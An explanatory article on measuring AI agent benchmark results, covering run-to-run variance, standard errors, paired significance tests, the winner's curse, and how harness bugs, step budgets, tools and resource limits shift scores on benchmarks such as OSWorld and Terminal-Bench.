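Long computer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 office workflows built from 23 real web applications, such as accounting and customer-management systems. Most of the workflows take more than 100 steps, and agents earn partial credit at checkpoints.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one of these, a personnel grievance, three times from the same starting state. Its partial scores were 0% (no checkpoints satisfied), 21.4% and 67.9%. In the best attempt, it finished the personnel records, entered both expenses and created all three follow-up tasks. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% every time.

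Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to finish. Shi and colleagues rule out the environment as a cause because they reset it before each attempt. A reset isn't enough to rule it out, because it restores the data but doesn't guarantee that every page loads at the same speed.

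For four models, taking each task's best score from three attempts gave an average about 8 points higher than the average for one attempt. This difference measures how much a user could gain from retries if something could pick out the best result. It isn't an error margin for a single run, because the best of three can never be lower than the first.

The overall score also varies much less between runs than the scores on individual workflows. Even if each workflow's partial score had a standard deviation of 30 points, and the workflows varied independently, the average over 106 workflows would have a standard deviation of only about 3 points.

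### A higher average with fewer dependable tasks

An agent's average score can improve without the agent becoming more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. If an agent solves a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They combine consistency with other measures, such as whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over two years, this combined measure of reliability improved much less than accuracy.

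Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, three times each on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks in office work, online commerce, data analysis and web research. Agents complete these tasks by calling software tools instead of clicking on a screen. The average share of tasks solved per run (pass@1) rose from 59.3% with Opus 4.7 to 59.9% with Opus 4.8, and the share solved in at least one of the three runs (pass@3) rose from 66.7% to 67.6%. But the share solved in all three runs (pass^3) fell from 52.8% to 48.1%.

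Each model attempted each of the 108 tasks three times, so these percentages are enough to calculate how many tasks it solved zero, one, two or three times.

| Successes in three attempts | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 tasks | 35 tasks |
| 1 | 9 tasks | 4 tasks |
| 2 | 6 tasks | 17 tasks |
| 3 | 57 tasks | 52 tasks |
| **Total successes** | **192 of 324** | **194 of 324** |

Opus 4.8 had two more successes in total, but the number of tasks it solved in all three runs was five lower, and the number it solved in exactly two was much higher. Its consistency, by Rabanser and colleagues' formula, was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the other model. Most of the tasks in the top row are probably weak evidence about either model, because Anthropic estimates that roughly a quarter of Toolathlon's tasks are impossible to pass as published.

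Opus 4.8 would rank first by pass@1, but Opus 4.7 had the better record in this test for a user who needs the same job done correctly every time. Neither difference is strong evidence about the models, because one unlucky attempt can move a task from the bottom row to the row above, and Opus 4.8's higher average comes from two extra successes in 324 attempts.

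## When is a gap between two agents larger than chance?

Claude Fable 5 scored 2.6 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld-Verified. How to interpret this gap depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer might ask which agent does better on these 361 tasks, while a company choosing an agent for its office needs to know which would do better on other tasks of the same kind.

For the developer, the tasks are fixed, so only chance differences between runs matter, such as whether an agent happens to choose noon for the rental car. The company also has to account for chance in the choice of tasks, because an equally reasonable set of spreadsheets, settings and slides might have suited Opus 5 better. A claim about similar tasks therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim about the benchmark's own tasks.

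*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy." The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the paper, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two language models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

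### The standard error of one score

A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between a measured score and the value it estimates. To calculate it, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the benchmark's tasks as a random sample from an endless pool of similar tasks.

Suppose an agent would solve a share *p* of the pool. A randomly drawn task then gets a grade of 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The variance of the grade, which is its average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², or simply *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent grades add up, so the total for *N* tasks has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *N* to get a success rate divides the variance by *N*². The square root turns the result back into a distance, in percentage points:

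SE = 100 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% on OSWorld's 361 tasks, so the standard error of a single run is about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that score, from about 57.6% to 67.6%. If evaluators repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the same pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate on that pool.

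This standard error combines two kinds of luck, and Miller shows how to separate them. If *p*ᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task *i*, then

SE² = 100² × (variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *N*.

The squared standard error is the sum of two variances, one from which tasks the evaluators drew and one from run-to-run noise. For this agent, the standard error was 2.55 points and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so task sampling contributed √(2.55² − 1.5²), or about 2.1 points.

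Averaging several runs reduces only the run-to-run part:

| Runs averaged | Standard error for these 361 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 |

After ten runs on OSWorld, the evaluators know the agent's score on that benchmark quite precisely, but they know little more about how it would score on similar tasks than they did after one run.

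The pool of similar tasks is an idealization. Nine students wrote OSWorld's tasks, so the pool is roughly the other tasks those students might have written, which may differ from the work done at any particular company.

### Fable 5 against Opus 5

By the same formula, the standard error is 1.8 points for Fable 5's 86.0% and 2.0 points for Opus 5's 83.4%. If the two results were independent, their variances would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 2.0²), or about 2.7 points. The gap of 2.6 points is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to +7.8 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from Opus 5 being somewhat better at such tasks to Fable 5 being much better.

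If the comparison is limited to these 361 tasks, the only source of chance is run-to-run noise. We don't know how much either agent's score varies between runs. If both had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the standard error of the gap would be 1.4 points, and the lead would be 1.8 standard errors. With 1.5 points each, those figures would be 2.1 points and 1.2 standard errors. Either way, the lead is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so one run of each agent is not enough to establish which is better, even on OSWorld's own tasks.

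### Counting the tasks that separate the agents

The calculation of 2.7 points does not account for both agents having attempted the same tasks. If OSWorld contains many easy tasks, both scores rise and the gap barely changes. A paired comparison accounts for this overlap by comparing the agents task by task. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires only the individual grades, with no further runs.

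Suppose both agents delete Amazon's cookies successfully and both fail the impossible battery task. Neither result says anything about which agent is better. Only the discordant tasks matter, meaning those that one agent solved and the other did not. Let *b* be the number that only Fable 5 solved and *c* the number that only Opus 5 solved. Its lead is *b* − *c*, about nine tasks, and the standard error of the gap is

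SE = (100 / *N*) × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*).

Yutori's copy of the leaderboard lists only total scores, so the splits below are invented. In each one, Fable 5 leads by exactly nine tasks, or 2.5 points.

| Only Fable 5 solved | Only Opus 5 solved | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Exact McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1.1 points | +0.4 to +4.6 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 11 | 1.5 | −0.5 to +5.5 | 0.15 |
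| 30 | 21 | 2.0 | −1.4 to +6.4 | 0.26 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which treats each discordant task as a coin toss. If the agents were equally good, each such task would be equally likely to go to either of them. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of AI-written data analysis code, gives the exact calculation. In its usual form, for *b* larger than *c*, it is

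*p* = 2 × Pr(*X* ≥ *b*),

where *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. The factor of 2 counts equally lopsided results in favor of the other agent. For 12 against 3, the chance of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768, or 0.0176, so *p* is 0.035. For 20 against 11, *p* is 0.15.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. A nine-task lead meets this standard only if the agents have different outcomes on 17 tasks or fewer. At 17, the leading agent passes 13 tasks that the other fails and fails 4 that the other passes, which gives *p* = 0.049.

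A 12-against-3 split would mean the two models disagreed on only 15 tasks, which is unusually few. In the *GUI-HARVEST* experiments described earlier, each of six models had mixed results on 43 to 74 OSWorld tasks over three runs. By the formula in that section, two runs of one model would disagree on about two thirds as many, or 29 to 49 tasks. Two different models should, on average, disagree at least as often as two runs of the same model. Unless Fable 5 and Opus 5 are much more consistent than those six models, the 12-against-3 split is too optimistic, and the real *p*-value is probably well above 0.05.

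Some evaluators use a quicker version of McNemar's test, which compares (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) with a chi-squared distribution. It works well with many discordant tasks but can mislead with few. If 14 discordant tasks favor one agent and 5 favor the other, it gives a *p*-value of 0.039, while the exact test gives 0.064. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, uses the exact test for this reason. It also publishes the discordant counts, so readers can see how few attempts a difference may depend on.

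### The same lead, with different verdicts

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied paired tests to real OSWorld results. They counted a task as reliably solved if an agent passed it in all three runs, then used the quicker version of McNemar's test to see whether a change in the setup had changed the number of reliably solved tasks.

In one experiment, agents received plans based on earlier attempts. After the first round of plans, GPT-5 reliably solved a net 15 more tasks than before, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved a net 15 fewer. Although the two changes were the same size, only Claude's was statistically significant. By the paper's formula, a net change of 15 is significant only if at most 57 tasks changed status, so fewer of Claude's tasks must have changed than GPT-5's.

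They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the number of successes in each task's three runs. It ranks the tasks by the size of the change in successes and tests whether the gains outweigh the losses. It can detect an improvement from one success to two, which the stricter count of reliably solved tasks misses. When Kimi K2.5 received clearer instructions, its net gain of nine reliably solved tasks was not significant, but its gain in successes per task was.

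With only one run of each agent, a paired test can't show which agent is better at a particular task, because either result could be luck. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how agents reuse corrected experience, makes the same point about its own single runs. Its intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the tasks along with all their results. They show how much the average depends on the choice of tasks, but not how reliably an agent would repeat its result on a given task.

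### What a *p*-value means

The *p*-value of 0.15 for the 20-against-11 split means that a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if every discordant task were a fair coin toss. It is not the probability that the agents are equal, which also depends on how plausible equality was before the test.

A result that is not significant does not show that the agents are equal. The interval for this split runs from −0.5 to +5.5 points, so the data fit a five-point advantage for Fable 5 better than a one-point advantage for Opus 5. A test with 31 discordant tasks is also likely to miss a real gap of this size. Significance requires a split of at least 22 to 9, which an agent with a real advantage of about 20 to 11 would reach only about 30% of the time.

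Bayesian methods give the probability that one agent is better. If we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, and ignore the pairing, the two official scores imply a probability of a little over 80% that Fable 5 has the higher success rate on similar tasks. Someone who had to choose between the two today, at the same price, could sensibly choose Fable 5, but announcing that it is better at computer use would require more evidence.

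Comparing the agents' separate intervals can also be misleading. Fable 5's interval runs from 82.4% to 89.6% and Opus 5's from 79.6% to 87.2%, an overlap of 4.8 points. The intervals would still overlap if the tasks that only one agent solved were split 12 to 3, even though the paired test would then be significant. To judge the gap, a reader needs an interval for the difference between the two scores.

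The 0.05 threshold is less reliable when researchers make many comparisons, because up to one in twenty comparisons of equal agents will pass by luck. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) compared its own agent software with three alternatives on three tasks, with nine or ten paired attempts in each of the nine comparisons. Its software finished more attempts in all nine. In one comparison, there were six pairs in which only one agent finished, and it was the paper's software each time, which gives a *p*-value of 0.031. The Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows, raised this to 0.28, and no comparison remained significant.

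Whether a result is significant can depend on which comparisons the correction includes. One finding in *After the Fix* has a *p*-value of 0.025 when corrected for a group of six tests and 0.075 when corrected for all 24. A leaderboard with 68 entries allows 2,278 pairwise comparisons, so a reader who looks for significant gaps will find some even if the agents are equally good.

### When there are only 108 tasks

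OSWorld 2.0 has fewer than a third as many tasks as OSWorld, so its success rates are less precise. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the developers' tests, completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks. The standard error is 3.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 13.0% to 28.2%.

GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks, about eight fewer than the other agent. If the two agents' results are treated as independent, the gap of 7.6 points is about 1.5 times its standard error of 5.1 points. A paired test counts only the tasks that one agent completed and the other failed. An eight-task lead would be significant at the 0.05 level if there were 12 or fewer such tasks (a 10 to 2 split gives p = 0.039), but not if there were 14 (11 to 3 gives p = 0.057).

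With one run per agent, a lead of five tasks or fewer is never significant at the 0.05 level in an exact paired test. Even if one agent solves five tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails, the *p*-value is 0.0625. Five tasks are 1.4 points on OSWorld but 4.6 points on OSWorld 2.0.

These intervals are less reliable on small benchmarks. The figure of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell curve. Miller recommends intervals based on this theorem. In a reply, *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that such intervals are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95%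 of the time.

The problem with the usual formula is easiest to see at very low or high scores. It gives an agent that solves all its tasks a standard error of zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty left. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed three tasks in OSWorld 2.0, or 2.8%, and the usual interval runs from −0.3% to 5.9%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval includes every success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it uses the variance at each of those rates rather than at the observed one. It is

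(*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*),

where *p* is the observed success rate and *z* is 1.96. The correction matters a great deal for Qwen but little for the leader:

| Agent on OSWorld 2.0 | Success rate | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 13.0% to 28.2% | 14.0% to 29.2% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | −0.3% to 5.9% | 0.9% to 7.9% |

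Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their papers' titles may suggest. Both want developers to publish error bars, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual way of computing them for benchmarks with thousands of tasks, though they deliberately give no exact cutoff. OSWorld, with 361 tasks, is near the size where that method becomes unreliable, but for scores around 60% or 80% the choice of interval matters much less than comparing the two agents task by task.

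Even large benchmarks leave a few points of uncertainty. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) has 849 tasks in which AI systems prove that software is correct, and its 95% intervals range from ±1.6 to ±3.4 points.

### Related tasks

All the standard errors so far assume that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks are variants of one template, an agent that can't use a menu they all require may fail all ten. Those ten results then provide little more information than one would.

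Miller's solution is to group related tasks into clusters and add a term for pairs of tasks in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (100² / *N*²) × Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*),

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the grades of two different tasks in one cluster, *r̄* is the average grade, and the sum covers every ordered pair of this kind. If related tasks tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

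Accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated it with and without this adjustment for Anthropic models on three text benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

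Computer-use benchmarks based on templates have the same problem. WebArena's 812 tasks share 241 templates. At a success rate of 50%, its standard error would be 1.8 points if all tasks were independent and 3.2 points if tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, assuming templates of equal size. For WorkArena, which has about 23,000 tasks from 29 templates, the corresponding values are 0.3 and 9.3 points. The true standard errors lie between these values, and calculating them requires task-level grades.

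*EgoUseBench* (2026), a computer-use benchmark based on first-person video recordings, treats tasks from the same recording as related. It averages results within each recording, then across recordings, and its bootstrap resamples whole recordings instead of single tasks. Related tasks are less of a problem in OSWorld because its 369 tasks have 302 different starting states, but tasks in the same application still share menus and file formats.

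Miller's clustered intervals don't fully solve the problem for small benchmarks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they were also too narrow when there were few tasks. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own difficulty contained the true value as often as they should at every benchmark size they tested.

### The best of ten equal agents

The tests above suit two agents chosen before anyone saw their scores. Headlines are usually about the agent at the top of a list, which is there partly by luck.

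Suppose ten equally good agents are each run once, and their scores follow a bell curve with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest score will be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 2.3 points, above the mean, and the second highest will be 1.5 points above it. The winner will therefore lead by an average of about 0.8 points, or three OSWorld tasks, by chance alone.

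The same thing happens when a developer tries ten prompts, harness settings or versions of a model and publishes the best score. Even if the changes had no effect, the published score would be about 2.3 points too high. The expected excess is 1.7 points with five attempts and 2.8 with twenty.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on public leaderboards. They studied the luck that comes from which tasks a benchmark happens to include. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of about 270 of the 500 tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score with the same model's score on all 500 tasks. After scaling the average excess to the full benchmark, they estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high.

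Many reported advances are smaller than that. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The ranking was also uncertain. Each of the two leaders finished first in only about 30% of the samples, and 13 models had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and measured its score again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method treats the tasks as independent, but Xu and colleagues report that the results for SWE-bench change little under other assumptions.

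A developer can remove the effect of a lucky run by running the winning agent again and reporting only the new score, which played no part in the selection. A rerun doesn't help if the agent won because the benchmark's tasks happened to suit it, and the developer needs new tasks to detect that.

### How many runs?

The number of runs needed to compare two agents on a fixed benchmark depends on the size of the gap and the spread between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

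runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the real gap. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. This chance is called the test's power. The 2 appears because both agents contribute noise.

| Real gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
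| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The spreads are the smallest, median and largest that Bjarnason and colleagues observed on SWE-bench Verified. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a real gap of 2.6 points, like the one between Fable 5 and Opus 5, would take about six runs of each agent at the median spread. For very small numbers of runs, the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed, because evaluators would also have to estimate σ from those runs.

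Comparing agents on a single task requires far more repeated runs than comparing them on a whole benchmark. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment on flight delays, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons based on three runs. They estimate that detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Lowering the model's temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It changes the agent being tested and, as Miller points out, can increase the part of the standard error that comes from variance between questions. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If temperature 0 made it always choose its more likely answer, it would always get some questions right and always get the others wrong. The run-to-run noise would disappear, but the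 variance between questions would triple.

### What only more tasks can fix

More runs can establish which agent is better on OSWorld's tasks, but those tasks are still only a sample of computer work. In one of Miller's examples, where each model answers 198 questions once, the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points. Even with unlimited answers it would be about 6.6 points, because there are still only 198 questions.

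If each agent runs once on OSWorld, the gap between them must be at least about 4.3 points for a paired comparison to detect it 80% of the time when they disagree on 31 tasks (one agent passes and the other fails), and about 5.5 points when they disagree on 51. On OSWorld 2.0, the gap must be at least about 9 points when they disagree on 12 tasks and 12 points when they disagree on 20. Most gaps between neighboring models on these leaderboards are smaller than this.

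Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point gap 80% of the time, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That figure depends on assumptions about how closely the two models' results agree. If two agents disagree on 8.6% of tasks, as in the 20-against-11 example, and each runs once, detecting a three-point gap would take about 750 tasks, a two-point gap about 1,700 and a one-point gap about 6,700.

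New tasks are more useful than repeated ones for estimating how well an agent would do on similar tasks. Suppose evaluators can run 1,083 attempts with Agent S3. Running OSWorld's 361 tasks three times each would give a standard error of 2.2 points, while running 1,083 different tasks once each would give 1.5 points. But writing the other 722 tasks would take more than 2,000 hours at OSWorld's rate of about three hours per task for the checker and the starting state.

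Statistical modeling can extract somewhat more information from the same results. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. NIST reports that this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. However, it requires additional assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, and if these are wrong, the narrower intervals may be wrong too.

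Adding more runs, or more tasks written by the same people, shrinks the standard error but does not reduce systematic errors in the comparison, such as a checker that rejects one agent's style of solution or a harness that helps one agent more.

### The price of precision

Repeated runs are expensive for long tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72.40 per task in its best configuration, so one run of 108 tasks cost about $7,800.

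| Agent | Approximate cost per task | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | $7,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | $3,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | $2,800 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | $260 |

Nine runs of Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 would cost about $70,000 and would probably not be enough to detect a two-point gap. The figure of nine is based on a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the standard deviation is larger on a benchmark with fewer tasks. If Opus 4.8 had the same mix of certain and uncertain tasks on OSWorld 2.0 as GPT-5 had on OSWorld, its standard deviation would be about 2.7 points. Detecting a two-point gap would then take around 30 runs of each agent, and the Opus 4.8 runs alone would cost about $235,000.

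Publishing the task-by-task grades from runs a developer has already paid for costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone could then count the discordant tasks between Fable 5 and Opus 5 and replace the invented splits with the real one.

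## How much can the test setup move a score?

A fault in the harness is present in every run, so repeated runs and task-by-task grades won't reveal it. Anthropic found one in its own OSWorld-Verified setup in May 2026. Its harness gives Claude a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and lets the model batch several actions into one turn. The zoom tool had a bug that appeared when Claude combined it with batched actions. Anthropic fixed the bug and raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000.

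It then retested older models and found that it had been underreporting their scores. The comparison site LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.7's original score as 78.0%, and Anthropic had reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Model | Old setup | New setup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 82.8% | +4.8 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | 85.4% | +5.8 points |

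The models had not changed, but their scores rose by the equivalent of about 17 and 21 tasks, both more than Fable 5's nine-task lead over Opus 5.

Anthropic made the two changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The bug fix corrected an error, but the higher token limit made the test more generous by letting the agent reason longer before acting.

### A gain that came mostly from the harness

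Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in the new setup, which is 5.4 points above its predecessor's original score. LLM Stats marks this gain with an asterisk because part of it comes from the harness. The rerun of Opus 4.7 makes it possible to split the gain:

published gain = (new model − old model, both in the new setup) + (new setup − old setup, both with the old model)

5.4 = (83.4 − 82.8) + (82.8 − 78.0) = 0.6 + 4.8.

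Almost nine tenths of the apparent improvement came from the setup. The other 0.6 points amount to about two tasks, which is well within the range of chance. The split might have been slightly different if Anthropic had also run Opus 4.8 in the old setup, because the changes helped some models more than others. Mythos Preview gained a full point more than Opus 4.7.

Comparing scores from different setups can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a reported score of 78.7%, was 0.7 points ahead of Opus 4.7 before the revision and 4.1 points behind afterward. Its score doesn't reflect the same changes, because Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their developers' publications or from leaderboards. Opus 4.8 appears to beat Mythos Preview by 3.8 points when compared with Mythos Preview's April score, but it trails by 2.0 points when both use the new setup.

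Corrections like this will probably raise scores more often than they lower them, because developers have more reason to look for a bug when their model does worse than expected.

### What counts as a step?

A small step budget can lower a score considerably. In the official OSWorld-Verified results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The first 35 extra steps added 15.2 points, and the next 50 added 4.8. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions if nothing goes wrong, but agents also spend steps looking around, checking their work and undoing mistakes. An agent that reaches the limit just before saving the file usually scores zero.

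Claude Sonnet 4 did not benefit in the same way, scoring 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100. The drop may well be chance, as explained in the section on repeated runs. A larger budget helps an agent only if it can use the extra steps to recover from its mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 led Sonnet 4 by 14.2 points with 50 steps and by 21.5 with 100, and the lead would have grown to 19.0 points even if Sonnet 4 had kept its 43.9%.

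Two agents with the same step budget can do different amounts of work if only one can batch several actions into a step. When filling in a form, that agent can type a name, press Tab and type an address in one step, while the other needs three. But the model doesn't see the screen between batched actions, so if the cursor starts in the wrong field, all the text goes to the wrong place.

On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks with one action per step and 18.2% with batching. The 4.3-point difference equals between four and five tasks. It would increase the model's lead over GPT-5.5, which completed 13.0%, from 0.9 points to 5.2.

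Batching matters more when steps are scarce. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores for agents limited to 150 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with batching, and Opus 4.7 scored 20.3% without it. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, where one recorded attempt ran to 493 steps, the same models had partial scores of 49.5% and 49.1%, a gap of 0.4 points instead of 26.4. The entries may differ in other ways, but Opus 4.7 most likely scored lower on the leaderboard because it was running out of steps.

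### Tools, reasoning effort and extra attempts

Giving models access to tools can change which one scores highest. In each of ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 tasks, a model has to find a particular button or other element in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. Anthropic tested two of its models with and without a set of Python tools for cropping and analyzing the image.

| Model | Without tools | With Python tools |
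|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 90.7% |

Mythos 5 scores 8.0 points higher than Mythos Preview without the tools and 2.3 points lower with them. The models also received images of different sizes, because Anthropic shrank screenshots to fit what each model supports: at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview may have gained more from cropping because it started with blurrier images.

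This test covers only finding things on a screen. In full desktop tasks, a code tool can also do the work itself, as in the spreadsheet example with the blank cells. So even on the same 361 tasks, the score of an agent with a separate channel for running code measures something different from the score of an agent with only a mouse and keyboard.

Developers can also choose how much a model reasons before it answers, usually through a setting called effort. Anthropic found that on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort matched Opus 4.7 at its highest. Opus 4.8's best score was 69.2% and Opus 4.7's was 64.3%, so changing the effort setting moved Opus 4.8's score by about five points, as much as the gap between the two models' best scores.

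A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at high effort and $2,992 at maximum effort. Opus 4.7 did better at maximum effort, finishing with $10,937 compared with $7,971 at high effort.

Some gaps between models are so large that the effort setting hardly affects which one scores higher. Anthropic reports that on the coding test FrontierCode, Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other tested model at any effort level.

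Choosing among several attempts at each task also raises a score. Agent S3 gained 7.3 points by using ten attempts per task. This is a legitimate way to build a product, but it costs roughly ten times as much, and the result is not comparable with another agent's average for a single attempt.

Safeguards are also part of the test setup. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes some requests on sensitive topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 did this in 20.9% of its attempts and scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score reflects the system most customers can use, though Mythos 5's score is closer to what the underlying model can do.

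### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

The best experiment on the effect of hardware comes from coding. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service and could not match the scores on the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks failed because of container problems, most of them unrelated to the model.

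The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Software that runs containers has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation, which a container can always use, and the hard limit. The software shuts down any container that exceeds its memory limit. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed such spikes.

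Anthropic then tested six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (*p* = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

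Raising the resource limits to about three times the recommended level led to far fewer container crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

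One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how a memory limit can favor one AI model over another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. If the limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first works only if the memory limit is high enough.

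The same experiment had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, which is unsurprising because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and raising the memory to as much as five times the baseline added 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this.

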